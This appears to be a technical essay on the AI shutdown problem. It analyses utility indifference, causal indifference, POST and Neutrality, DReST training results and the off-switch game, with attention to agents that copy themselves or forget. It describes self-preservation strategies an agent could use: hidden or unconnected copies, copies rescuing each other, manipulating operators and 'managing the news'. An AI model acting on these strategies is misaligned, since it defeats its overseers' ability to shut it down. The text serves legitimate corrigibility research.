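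Without the correction, the agent might have written the routine. If the chance of a press were 10%, writing the routine would be worth 89.1 (0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 0) and leaving it out would be worth −10 (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000). But that agent would also have a strong incentive to prevent the press, which is the problem the correction was meant to solve.

Soares and colleagues state explicitly that U fails to meet the fourth desideratum, and they trace this to a conflict with the fifth. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser until someone presses the button can't also give up U_N for precautions that matter only after a press. It is also unclear how much U_N the agent should give up, since, as they note, one that put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else might waste resources repeatedly verifying that it could still shut down. They suggest that a solution may have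 to abandon utility maximisation, and one later proposal, POST, does drop preferences between histories that end in shutdown at different times.

The failure can occur without a second decision-maker. A bulldozer with a simple controller is enough, provided that it keeps running after the agent has stopped. The failure does require that making a machine obedient take extra work or resources. When a program copies its own parameters, it copies its goals with no extra work, so an obedient copy may well be easier to make than a disobedient one, and the agent would then make the obedient copy. But the button's signal also has to reach the new machine, and copying the parameters doesn't set up that connection.

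One response is to penalise the agent for building machines that ignore the button. Soares and colleagues considered this unsatisfactory because the agent would still gain by finding a way to build them that the penalty's definition didn't cover. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, uses a penalty anyway and makes it larger than anything the agent could gain on its task. This reverses Theorem 6, since no saving is then large enough to justify a disobedient successor. The proof assumes a known set of actions that create such successors, and Hudson doesn't attempt to define that set fully.

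The details of the correction also matter. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a naive version that gives the agent the utility it expects at the point where it has already reached the button. The agent can still gain utility by avoiding that point, or by turning itself into an agent without a button. Soares and colleagues report that a version Armstrong was then preparing for publication avoids the problem with successors, though it still makes agents act as if they had false beliefs. Koen Holtman claimed in 2019 to have met the fourth desideratum with a more elaborate correction.

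An agent may also pass on its task without passing on the correction. Armstrong thought that an AI redesigning its own goals would normally keep the correction, since it would have no reason to remove it, but he warned that this wasn't guaranteed. For example, another agent might threaten to blow up any AI that had the correction. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) found that an agent using a related correction, which smooths the switch from one reward function to another, would neither gain nor lose by deleting it. They suggested changing the formula slightly to give the agent a small incentive to keep it.

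### One button for all copies, or one each

If a successor is a copy that makes its own choices, the engineers also have to decide which copies each button stops and which losses the correction covers. The figures in this part are invented, and the copies share one goal.

Suppose a single button stops both the program and its copy. The work is worth 10 if nobody presses and nothing after a press, so the engineers add a correction of 10 after a press, calculated from the first program's action alone. The copy then takes on extra work, which raises the value without a press to 12. A press now yields 2 less than no press, so either program has a reason to prevent it. Soares and colleagues describe a similar problem for a lone agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. Theorem 4 can be repaired here by making the correction depend on what every copy does, so f(a₁) becomes f(a₁,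 b₁), where b₁ is the copy's action.

Suppose that each program now has its own button. The work is worth 10 if both programs run, 9 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Pressing the first program's button lowers the value by only 1, because the copy carries on. Armstrong's formula still counts work done after the press, so the correction should be 1. Engineers who didn't know about the copy might assume that a press ended all the work and set the correction to 10. The total after a press would then be 9 + 10 = 19, compared with 10 otherwise, and the program would have a reason to get itself shut down. If there is no copy, a correction of 1 gives the program a reason to resist, because a press leaves it with 1 instead of 9.

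Corrections that work when only one button is pressed can fail when both are. Suppose pressing either button adds a correction of 1, and someone has already pressed the first. The remaining program expects 9 + 1 = 10 if it keeps running and 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 if someone stops it too, so it would give up as much as 8 in utility to prevent a press that was otherwise certain. Armstrong's grouping fixes this by treating the first press as part of the history leading up to the second, which makes the second correction 9 and brings the total back to 10. But whoever calculates that correction has to know that the first program has stopped.

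In Soares and colleagues' version, U_S can penalise the first program for leaving a copy running. Before the button is pressed, f fully offsets this penalty, so the program has no incentive to make the copy stoppable. After the press, the program acts on U_S alone and will try to stop the copy, but by then it may be unable to.

### When the agent forgets its history

None of the published results mentioned so far covers an agent that forgets its history before the press. The following calculation illustrates what can happen.

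Suppose two histories, a and b, are equally likely. In history a, the agent has found a way to score well that alarms its programmers, so the probability of a press is 0.9, and its utility without a press is 10. In history b, the agent has found no such way. The probability of a press is 0.1, and its utility without a press is 0. In both histories, its utility after a press is 0 before any correction.

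With separate corrections of 10 for history a and 0 for history b, the agent gets 10 in a and 0 in b whether or not anyone presses. It expects 5 overall and can't raise this by changing the probability of a press. This holds even if the agent forgets which history it is in, because neither amount depends on the press, so their average doesn't either.

Things go wrong if the agent calculates the correction after forgetting. It then has only one correction for both histories, equal to the average utility across all the worlds where nobody presses:

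(0.5 × 0.1 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.

Most of the worlds without a press belong to history b, where the agent has nothing to lose, so the pooled correction is far too small for history a. Now suppose some action raises both press probabilities by d. With the correction still at 1, expected utility is

½[(0.1 − d) × 10 + (0.9 + d) × 1] + ½[(0.9 − d) × 0 + (0.1 + d) × 1] = 1 − 4d.

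The agent is no longer indifferent, and would give up as much as 0.4 utility to lower both probabilities by 0.1. Recalculating the correction to match the new probabilities strengthens this incentive. The pooled correction and the agent's expected utility then both rise to about 1.67, and the agent would give up as much as 0.67 utility.

If the two press probabilities are equal, the pooled correction is 5 and the agent expects 5, whatever their value. Armstrong's Lemma 3.1 requires this equality, allowing one correction to cover several groups of histories when X is independent of everything before it. Armstrong recommended something like a quantum measurement for X, partly to keep its probability constant. A shutdown button can't easily meet this condition, since it is useful mainly because people are more likely to press it when they see something wrong.

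Utility indifference can therefore be repaired for an agent that forgets, but either the press must be independent of whatever the agent has forgotten, or the correction must come from a record that forgetting doesn't affect. The second condition seems more realistic. The literature usually assumes it without discussing forgetting. Armstrong and O'Rourke define both rewards and policies on the agent's complete history, and Soares and colleagues note that an agent with many decisions would need a bonus and a penalty for every partial history.

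The same calculation applies to copies. Suppose half the instances of a model are in situation a and half in situation b, and they share a correction of 1. Instances that know they are in situation a stand to lose 9 from a press and will resist it, while those that know they are in situation b stand to gain 1 and will invite it.

### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues found another failure, which involves no forgetting. An agent will observe a coin toss along with the state of its button. It values heads at 10 and tails at 0, so its expected utility is 5 if it only watches. It could also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. By Theorem 4, the agent values each action by the average of U_N over the cases where the button isn't pressed. With the arm in place, those cases are all heads, so the average is 10 and the agent builds the arm, even though the arm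 can't affect the coin.

The agent acts as if committing to press the button after bad news would prevent the bad news. Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which the philosopher David Lewis criticised as "an irrational policy of managing the news". An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to causing damage after any bad news, so that somebody would press the button. Conversely, if the programmers tended to shut the agent down whenever it was about to do very well by its untrusted goal, it would have a reason to change the programmers.

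The coin example has the same flaw as the pooled correction, since f(a₁) is a single number covering both heads and tails. If the coin lands before the press, Armstrong's grouping puts heads and tails in separate groups, with corrections of 10 and 0. Watching and building the arm are then both worth 5. This assumes that the arm occasionally fails, since otherwise there would be no unpressed worlds after tails to average over, the kind of division by zero Armstrong warns about. But separate corrections don't help with successors, because the agent still ranks its actions by what would happen without a press.

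### Causal indifference

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might prevent news management, though they thought the successor problem would be harder to fix. Causal indifference, which Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, analysed, helps with both. The agent doesn't ask what it should expect given that nobody presses. It asks what would happen if something from outside set the button to unpressed, written do(no press), and what would happen if something set it to pressed. It then maximises

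E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)].

In the coin example, the outside intervention overrides the arm, so both actions are worth 5. In the construction example, writing the routine is worth 99 + 0 = 99, while leaving it out is worth 100 − 1,000 = −900. No correction cancels the penalty, so the agent writes the routine.

This also lets the designers control how much the agent will give up for an obedient successor. In Taylor's version, the first term has weight q and the second has weight 1 − q. The agent accepts a loss of ε in the first term for a gain of δ in the second whenever (1 − q)δ is greater than qε. As q approaches 1, the method becomes a variant of utility indifference. With the construction figures, the agent stops writing the routine once q is above about 0.999.

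In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference and causal indifference each lead to obedience under conditions that differ in what they assume about successors. For utility indifference, every first action the agent might choose has to leave some way of shutting everything down, including subagents. An agent that can profit from building an unstoppable machine may violate this condition. For causal indifference, it is enough that at least one fully obedient policy exists. The agent will choose such a policy if the penalty for failing to shut down is large enough. Both results also assume that indifferent agents leave the human able to recognise when shutdown is needed.

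The guarantee for causal indifference covers subagents because the shutdown variable includes them. The designers still have to define that variable so that it includes copies on rented servers and copies made by other copies. The model also has only one shutdown request. If each copy has its own button, the designers have to decide which buttons the imagined intervention sets, and the proposition doesn't cover that choice.

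Taylor identifies two other problems. To implement the method, she imagines a hidden die that very occasionally jams the button or presses it automatically, and an agent that cares only about those rare cases. Nothing the agent does to the button matters then, so it has no reason to interfere. The first problem is that the button's state in those cases also doesn't depend on whether people want to press it. The agent will therefore bet as if the two were unrelated, and another agent with ordinary beliefs could exploit this. The second problem arises when people push a jammed button, see that it hasn't worked and resort to bombs. Bombing would reduce the agent's utility in the cases it cares about, so the agent has a reason to prevent it, perhaps by manipulating people beforehand.

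Armstrong and O'Rourke use a similar approach in a more everyday example. A robot checks ages at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to people with wristbands. It gives everyone a wristband so that it can earn more reward for serving them. Human staff recheck one customer in a hundred, at random. If the robot's reward for serving drinks depends only on the rechecked customers, it gives wristbands only to people it believes are adults, because it can't influence or predict who will be rechecked.

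Causal indifference doesn't guarantee that people have the information they need to use the shutdown button well. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate a human who would otherwise have asked for a shutdown. The agents obey every request they receive, but the human's expected utility is −¼, compared with 0 for shutting down.

### Two subagents with vetoes

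*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) turns the two terms of causal indifference into two subagents that negotiate inside one AI. The first maximises U_N and acts as though the button will certainly stay unpressed. The second maximises U_S and acts as though the button will certainly be pressed. Both must consent to every action, and if either vetoes, the AI takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

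The first subagent is certain that the button won't be pressed, and the second is certain that it will be. They agree that whichever is right will take full control afterwards, and that until then every action must be at least as good as the default for both of them. In the construction example, doing nothing is worth 0 to both subagents. Machines without a halting routine are worth −1,000 to the second subagent, so it vetoes them. Machines with the routine are worth 99 to the first and 0 to the second, so both can accept them. The second subagent would also veto a successor that pursued only U_N, for the same reason. The designers don't have to list the forbidden kinds of successor in advance, but U_S has to rate them correctly.

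A commenter on the proposal suggested that both subagents, each expecting to win, might copy themselves everywhere and leave out the part that carries the button's signal, because neither doubts what the signal will be. Wentworth replied that copying is acceptable as long as the copies respect the signal, and that both subagents would want the signal to be accurate. The veto supports this reply, because the second subagent would block a copy without the signal if it behaved as though nobody had pressed the button, and the first would block it if it behaved as though somebody had. This argument depends on both subagents foreseeing how the copy will behave.

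The vetoes don't protect the button or the people who use it. Each subagent treats the button's state as independent of everything else in the world, so neither objects to an action that happens to kill the operators. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this. They are least confident in their claim that the agent won't manipulate the button, because bets with outside agents that have ordinary beliefs might give the agent a reason to. A bet could also give the other party a reason, because if the first subagent stakes a large sum on the button staying unpressed, whoever takes the bet profits by getting someone to press it. Whether the proposal works therefore depends partly on which other agents are around.

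Successors that keep acting after the first decision cause another problem. Another commenter described a successor that checks the button once and, if nobody has pressed it, pursues U_N forever. Both subagents could accept this, since the second is certain that the button will be pressed in time. The basic model has only one opportunity to press the button, so it doesn't cover what the successor does later. Wentworth and Lorell's extension adds a subagent for each time the button could first be pressed. A subagent that expects a later press would have reason to veto a successor that stops checking. But a further commenter pointed out that controlling an agent in detail this way, with a separate subagent for every possible series of instructions, would require exponentially many vetoes. Even if each subagent were unlikely to object, at least one almost certainly would.

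## Do the shutdown theorems hold when an agent has more than one lifetime?

Utility indifference is meant to balance an agent's utilities so that it has no stake in whether anyone presses its shutdown button. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proved three theorems that show why ordinary preferences rarely balance this way, and has since proposed training agents that have no preference about when they shut down. The theorems and the proposal both describe an agent with one lifetime, which ends at shutdown. An agent that copies itself may have several lifetimes that end at different times.

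### Three theorems about preferences and shutdown

Thornley considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely by trying to prevent it, or make a press more likely by trying to cause it. Either someone then presses the button and the agent shuts down immediately, or nobody does and the agent keeps running. The agent's choice affects only how likely each of these two states is.

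The First Theorem assumes the six hypotheses that Thorstad examines, which include transitive preferences and planning by backward induction. Let U be what the agent expects if the button stays unpressed and P what it expects after a press. An agent that prefers U to P will always try to prevent a press, and one that prefers P to U will always try to cause one. To prove this, Thornley first uses the hypothesis that the agent doesn't care about tampering in itself. U is then equally good whichever action led to it, and so is P. The three actions differ only in how likely they make U and P, so the agent picks the one that makes its preferred outcome most likely.

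The Second Theorem suggests that such preferences are common. It assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, complete, and don't depend on which other options are available. Completeness means that the agent either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent, in which case it would prefer either one if that option were slightly improved. Suppose an agent whose job is to discover facts can have a short life or a long one, and can find from 0 to 5 facts in either. Among lives of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent about at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference that could give it a reason to interfere with the button.

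For the Third Theorem, Thornley writes a life as a list of the utility gained at each step, so ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ is a life with 6 at step 1, 2 at step 2 and a shutdown at step 3. The theorem keeps the hypotheses of the Second and adds that the agent cares only about these utilities and when the button is pressed, and that it is patient enough to accept less now for more later. Such an agent will sometimes give up utility early on to prevent or cause a later shutdown. For example, an agent that would rather find 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1 will give up the 50 to avoid shutting down at step 2. More patient agents will give up more, but impatient agents aren't very useful.

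### Where the theorems assume one lifetime

In the First Theorem, the decision tree ends at the pressed state, so nobody makes choices after it. In the Third Theorem, the list of utilities ends at "shutdown". The Second Theorem doesn't involve shutdown, and the single-lifetime assumption enters only when Thornley applies the theorem to the short and long lives of one agent.

Thornley discusses copies as a way for an agent to avoid being shut down by the shutdown button. The agent might copy itself to new servers, get other agents to block the button, or create versions of itself that ignore the button. But the theorems don't cover how the agent's preferences about its own shutdown change once a copy exists.

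If a copy is already running, the proof of the First Theorem still works as long as P includes whatever the copy does after the original stops, and the copy's behaviour doesn't depend on which of the three actions the original took. If the copy makes its own choices, the original has to predict those too. But if there is only one task and the copy will finish it anyway, U and P are equally good, so the theorem no longer predicts interference. If the original and the copy each add to a running total, the original still prefers U and will try to keep the button from being pressed.

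The Third Theorem also holds, because its proof works whatever the shutdown life contains, including utility that a copy produces later. But the example of the 101 facts fails if a copy would find the same facts anyway, because the original then gains nothing by giving up its 50 to keep running.

Forgetting weakens the shutdown theorems less than one might expect. An agent that forgets whether it tampered with the button can still see whether anyone has pressed it, and the tampering did not change its preferences. The theorems are harder to apply to an absent-minded agent, because the later choice it is supposed to predict by backward induction may be the one it is making now.

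### From POST to Neutrality

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) avoids the shutdown theorems by dropping the assumption of completeness. It proposes training agents to satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions (informally, a possible life of the agent), and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Under POST, the agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between any two of different lengths.

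"Preference" here describes only behaviour: an agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X, and lacks a preference if it sometimes picks each. Unlike indifference, a lack of preference can persist when one option improves. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still do so after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, yet always choose mint with chips over mint without. If an agent satisfies POST, no improvement, however large, makes it prefer one trajectory to another of a different length.

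In response to the worry that this agent would resist shutdown at random, Thornley argues that a competent agent never faces a choice between one certain length and another. Whatever it does, it should assign some probability to every length, because an agent that assigned zero to a length could never change its mind about it. An early shutdown might be 1% likely if the agent resists and 99% likely if it doesn't, but both lengths are possible either way. Thornley calls such options same-length lotteries.

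POST and a few consistency conditions imply that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. A competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them. For example, someone who would be happy with any flavour on a prize wheel won't bribe the seller to bias the spin. So the agent won't give anything up to shift probability between lengths, a condition called Neutrality. More exactly, if X and Y are same-length lotteries, and X is at least as good as Y given every possible length and better given at least one, the agent always chooses X.

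In Thornley's example, an agent cares only about making paperclips and can allow or resist shutdown. If it resists, it makes one fewer paperclip at step 1.

| | Clips if shut down at step 2 | Clips if shut down at step 3 | Expected clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because allowing gives it one more paperclip at either length.

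To generalise from this case, Thornley needs a condition called Resisting Shutdown is Costly. For every way of resisting, there must be a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good given each length and better given at least one. If this condition holds, a neutral agent never resists, provided it never picks an option when it prefers another available one. Thornley thinks the condition almost always holds, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals.

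There are exceptions. An agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that was the best site, so Thornley recommends having several independent ways to shut it down. An agent might also take its survival after resisting as evidence that it is powerful and will make many more paperclips. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence, so the agent would put hardly any resources into resisting and would probably fail.

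### Neutrality+

Neutrality doesn't settle the choice between two options when each is better at a different length. Suppose an agent works to increase its user's bank balance. It can make $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first option is better if the agent shuts down before the next step, and the second is better if it doesn't.

Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. Under this condition, the agent works out the expected utility of each option given each length, adds these up and chooses the option with the highest total, ignoring how likely each length is. If the designers put both lengths on the same scale, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. The designers can give some lengths more weight by training the agent to be indifferent between particular gambles.

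An agent like this behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect its chances of shutting down at any given time. It therefore has no reason to resist shutdown, but it can also be reckless. It will steal $2 rather than earn $1, even if stealing raises the probability of an early shutdown from 1% to 99% and so probably costs the user another $100. Thornley acknowledges this downside but replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

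### An agent that copies itself

POST assumes that each trajectory has one length, and a list such as ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩ cannot represent anything that happens after shutdown. The following example is not Thornley's.

An agent makes 5 paperclips a step until it shuts down, at the start of either step 2 or step 3. At step 1 it can give up one paperclip to start a copy of itself. The copy makes 5 paperclips at each of steps 2 and 3, regardless of when the original shuts down. Copying doesn't affect when the original shuts down. The totals depend on which paperclips the agent counts.

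| Paperclips counted | Early shutdown: alone | Early shutdown: with copy | Late shutdown: alone | Late shutdown: with copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to the end of step 3 | 5 | 14 | 10 | 19 |
| All, until the original stops | 5 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Only those the original makes | 5 | 4 | 10 | 9 |

If the agent counts every paperclip made up to the end of step 3, copying is better at both lengths, so Neutrality requires it. The original never resists shutdown, and it halts as soon as the signal comes. The proof about its shutdown is still correct, but the copy keeps making paperclips.

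If the agent counts paperclips only until the original stops, copying does worse if shutdown comes early and better if it comes late, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Under Neutrality+ with equal scales, working alone scores 15 and copying scores 18, so the agent copies. It would work alone only if the designers had given early shutdown more than four times the weight of late shutdown.

An agent that counts only its own output won't copy itself, but it also has no reason to delegate, which is a serious drawback in an assistant.

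POST is compatible with all three ways of counting, since it allows almost any preferences among trajectories of the same length. The list notation best fits the second way. But in Thornley's main example of a well-aligned agent, the goal is a larger balance in the user's bank account, and a copy can keep adding to that balance after the original has stopped.

Now suppose the agent can connect the copy to its own button without giving up any paperclips, so that both halt together. The total is then 4 paperclips for an early shutdown and 14 for a late one, compared with 14 and 19 if the copy is unconnected. An agent that counts every paperclip would always leave the copy unconnected, and would give up as many as 5 more paperclips to do so. This goes further than Soares and colleagues' construction example, where the agent just wouldn't give anything up to make its machines obedient. The agent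 here keeps its copy off the button because the connection would make the copy's output, which the agent values, depend on how long the agent itself runs, which it is neutral about.

The definition of shutdown gives an agent another reason to copy itself. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal, so that a neutral robot will still take care not to get hit by a car. Under this definition, unplugging a server without sending the signal isn't a shutdown either. A neutral agent could reasonably keep a backup copy elsewhere to guard against power cuts, and the same backup would protect it from anyone who unplugged the server.

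### Thornley's replies about copies

Thornley gives several replies to the concern that a neutral agent might build new agents that resist shutdown. Copying a list of parameters is easy, and an exact copy of a neutral agent is also neutral. Making a non-neutral agent that is just as capable would be hard. The neutral agent would probably have to train it, and would then face its own alignment problem. People could also watch for and train against the creation of non-neutral agents more easily than they could for every possible kind of resistance.

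Another reply is that a neutral agent won't pay to hide what it builds. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf. Building it openly is slightly cheaper than building it secretly, but raises the probability of immediate shutdown from 1% to 99%. The neutral agent still builds it openly, so people can step in.

Exact copies of a neutral agent are also neutral, but each copy is neutral only about its own shutdown. Suppose two neutral copies, A and B, each make 5 paperclips a step and both count every paperclip. Operators are about to stop A at step 2. B can give up one paperclip to block A's button for a step, during which A will make another 5. This gains B 4 paperclips no matter when B itself shuts down, so Neutrality requires B to rescue A. A would do the same for B. Neither would give up any paperclips to protect itself, but the pair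 resist shutdown as effectively as if each protected itself. The condition that resistance leaves an agent worse off fails here because B comes out ahead by rescuing A, however long B runs.

A single button that stops both copies would solve this problem. B couldn't delay A's shutdown without delaying its own, and it won't give up anything to do that. But an agent that counts every paperclip has a reason to leave any new copy off the shared button, as calculated earlier.

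The difficulty of altering a copy offers little protection in these cases, because the agent doesn't have to alter anything. An exact copy on a server without a shutdown button is still neutral about the shutdown signal, but it never receives one. An agent could also start a model that somebody else trained without regard for neutrality. Thornley's reply is stronger against an agent that wants a successor with its own abilities and goals but without its neutrality.

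The reply about hiding works if discovery leads only to the original's early shutdown. If people also delete the copy, hiding it becomes worth giving up some paperclips. Suppose the agent gives up one paperclip to make a copy openly, and people delete the copy before it makes any. The totals are then 4 for an early shutdown and 9 for a late one, which is worse than working alone. If the agent instead gives up two paperclips to make a hidden copy, the totals are 13 and 18. A neutral agent that counts every paperclip will therefore hide the copy.

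Thornley has acknowledged some of these gaps. In an essay on an earlier version of the proposal, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, Thornley writes, "I haven't given multi-agent dynamics much thought yet", and expects that designers will have to train agents to adopt a separate goal of creating only corrigible subagents, which might be difficult. Neutrality might make such goals easier to instil. Suppose that repairing a broken shutdown button requires fixing ten wires, but training has given the agent a goal that fixing nine would satisfy. An ordinary money-maximiser has a reason to stop at nine, because a working button might lead to its shutdown, while a neutral agent has no such reason. This argument seems right for the agent's own button, but if the button belongs to a copy whose output the agent values, the agent again has a reason to stop at nine.

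### When has a group of copies shut down?

So far, length has meant the time when one particular agent stops. A designer could instead define a length for the whole group of copies. The possibilities below are again illustrations, and in each one the copies count every paperclip.

Defining the group's length as the time of the first shutdown works badly. Once one copy has stopped, that length is fixed, and the other copies can use resources to protect each other. It would even be worth starting a spare copy and letting it stop early in place of the rest.

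Using the time of the last shutdown is closer to the definition in *Human Control*, which includes subagents. An agent then gains nothing from a copy that only takes over when it stops. For any given time of last shutdown, the group would make one paperclip fewer than if the original had worked until then, so Neutrality rules out giving up a paperclip for the replacement. But copies that work side by side still make more than one agent alone, and they have a reason to keep each other running. If A will stop at step 2 and B at step 3, they make 15 paperclips in total. Keeping A running until step 3 raises the total to 20 without changing the time of the last shutdown, so B will give up as many as 5 paperclips to do it. The operators could expect no resistance to ending the whole project, but might have trouble stopping any one copy before the rest.

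A more thorough repair is to record every copy's shutdown time in a list and extend POST so that the agent has no preference between histories with different lists. Rescuing A changes the list from (2, 3) to (3, 3), so B won't give up anything to do it. This protects each button separately, but it makes the agents much less useful. Suppose the engineers sometimes start copies themselves, so that every list is possible whatever the agent does. For any given list, the agent has one more paperclip if it didn't spend one on the copy, so it will never spend a paperclip to start a helper, however productive. If copies can exist only when the agent makes them, then copying and not copying never produce the same list, and the agent chooses between them at random.

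The lists also separate histories by their number of agents, which strengthens the similarity Thornley notes between POST and views in population ethics that compare only populations of the same size. With five copies and ten possible shutdown times for each, there are 100,000 lists, and training would have to remove the agent's preferences among all of them.

### Why training for POST requires forgetting

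Most of the guarantees discussed so far get weaker when an agent forgets, but training for POST depends on forgetting. In a Markov decision process, the agent can always see which state it is in, and at least one optimal policy involves no randomising. An agent trained in such a process may therefore learn to choose the same trajectory length every time, which is a preference by Thornley's definition.

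*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) uses a different reward function, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), which reduces the agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length. The training environment also prevents the agent from observing or remembering which lengths it chose before.

An example shows why both parts are necessary. Suppose an agent trains for two episodes and chooses a short or a long trajectory in each. The full reward for an episode is 1, but the second episode's reward is halved if the agent chooses the same length as in the first.

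- An agent that always chooses the same length gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.
- An agent that tosses a coin in each episode gets 1.75 on average.
- An agent that remembers its first choice and switches gets 2.

Without memory, the agent does best by tossing a coin, which is what the designers want. In the absent-minded driver problem, the driver gains by randomising for the same reason.

An agent that remembers earlier episodes learns to alternate between short and long trajectories, so training would make it avoid shutdown in some episodes and seek it in others. After a short trajectory, another short one is worth 0.5 and a long one is worth 1, so the agent would give up almost half the full reward to avoid an early shutdown. After a long trajectory, it would give up just as much to cause one.

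Copies that train in parallel can supply this memory for each other if they can read a shared log of the lengths they have chosen, since each can then pick whichever length is under-used. Engineers would have to prevent the agent from accessing such logs, and any notes it leaves itself, during training. Memory after training seems less dangerous because the DReST reward no longer applies, though an agent that kept training during deployment would face the same incentive.

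Thornley does rely on memory in another part of the argument. Agents with incomplete preferences are vulnerable to money pumps, series of trades that leave them worse off. Suppose an agent can have a long trajectory worth 2. It might exchange this for a short one, since it has no preference between them, and then exchange the short one for a long one worth 1. Thornley's solution is for the agent to make a plan and stick to it, so that it refuses the worse long trajectory after giving up the better one. An agent that has forgotten the first trade can't do this, and neither can two copies that make one trade each without telling each other. The problem may be uncommon in deployment, where Thornley expects every choice to be between same-length lotteries. But Thornley raises a related concern in an earlier essay, that agents that avoid money pumps in this way may gradually come to act as if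 their preferences were complete.

### What the training experiments found

The first experiments used gridworlds, small mazes in which an agent collects coins and can step on a button to delay its shutdown. Thornley and colleagues scored agents on usefulness and neutrality, which Thorstad defines in full. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of each trajectory. Neutrality is −Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l), where Pr(L = l) is the probability that the trajectory has length l. With two possible lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The researchers found that simple agents trained with DReST learned to be both useful and neutral.

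*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to deep reinforcement learning and to language models. The deep reinforcement learning agents scored higher on usefulness than agents trained with a more conventional reward, by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C, two standard training algorithms. Two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, came close to the maximum usefulness score.

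Usefulness in this sense doesn't count the coins an agent misses by shutting down early. Thorstad describes a gridworld in which pressing a button extends the game from two steps to five and lets the agent reach a second coin. An ordinary agent learns to press it. A neutral agent presses it only about half the time, and would do the same if the longer game offered a thousand coins. Thorstad compares this to arguing that you shouldn't pay your taxes because you'd rather have kept the money whether or not you end up in jail. Thornley had already answered a similar objection by arguing that this reasoning goes wrong for people because they prefer some of the possible outcomes to others, whereas an agent that satisfies POST has no preference between the two game lengths. Thornley's reply defends the agent's consistency, but the user still gets fewer coins when the agent shuts down early.

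In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues also tested the language models in a situation unlike their training, where the models could give something up to influence when they shut down. The results were as follows.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after DReST | Llama before | Llama after DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
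| Share of prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

A strictly neutral agent would never pay to influence its shutdown, so the trained models are only partly neutral. How much this matters depends on how an operator runs them. If a model always gives its most likely answer, it will almost never pay. But operators often sample a language model's answers, and then its average probability of paying matters. If ten copies of Qwen sampled their choices independently, each with a 0.30 probability of paying, the chance that at least one would pay is about 97%.

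## Does an agent still defer to a human when other agents are acting too?

Utility indifference balances an agent's preferences about shutdown, and POST removes them. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the agent wants whatever a particular human wants but isn't sure what that is, so it lets the human, who knows better, switch it off. This argument depends on how much the human's decision is worth to the agent, which other agents can change.

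### One agent and one human

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent considering a single action. The action is worth u to the human, who knows u, but the agent has only a probability distribution over u. The agent can act at once, which yields u, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also wait, which means proposing the action and letting the human approve it or switch the agent off. The agent's utility is the same as the human's.

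A rational human approves the action if u is positive and switches the agent off if u is negative, so waiting yields whichever of u and 0 is larger. The agent's three options are therefore worth:

- acting: E[u]
- switching off: 0
- waiting: E[max(u, 0)]

Whatever u is, max(u, 0) is at least u and at least 0. The same holds on average, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. If the agent thinks u could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

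Suppose the agent sees an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, while waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the human blocks the action if it is bad. At 99% confidence, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9, so greater confidence shrinks the advantage of waiting but doesn't reverse it.

The agent gains from deferring only if the human's decision depends on u, the value of the action. Suppose lightning might strike the off switch instead, so that the action goes ahead with probability p whatever its value. Waiting is then worth p × E[u], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to utility indifference, where a press gives the agent no information about whether its plan was good.

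The proof assumes that the agent's goal is exactly the human's utility, that the human knows u and never errs, that asking doesn't reduce the payoff, and that there is only one round. It also assumes that the agent has no other way to learn about u. Setting the payoff to 0 after the human uses the switch assumes a fixed single agent, because the payoff is 0 only if nothing else continues the action.

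### A human who makes mistakes

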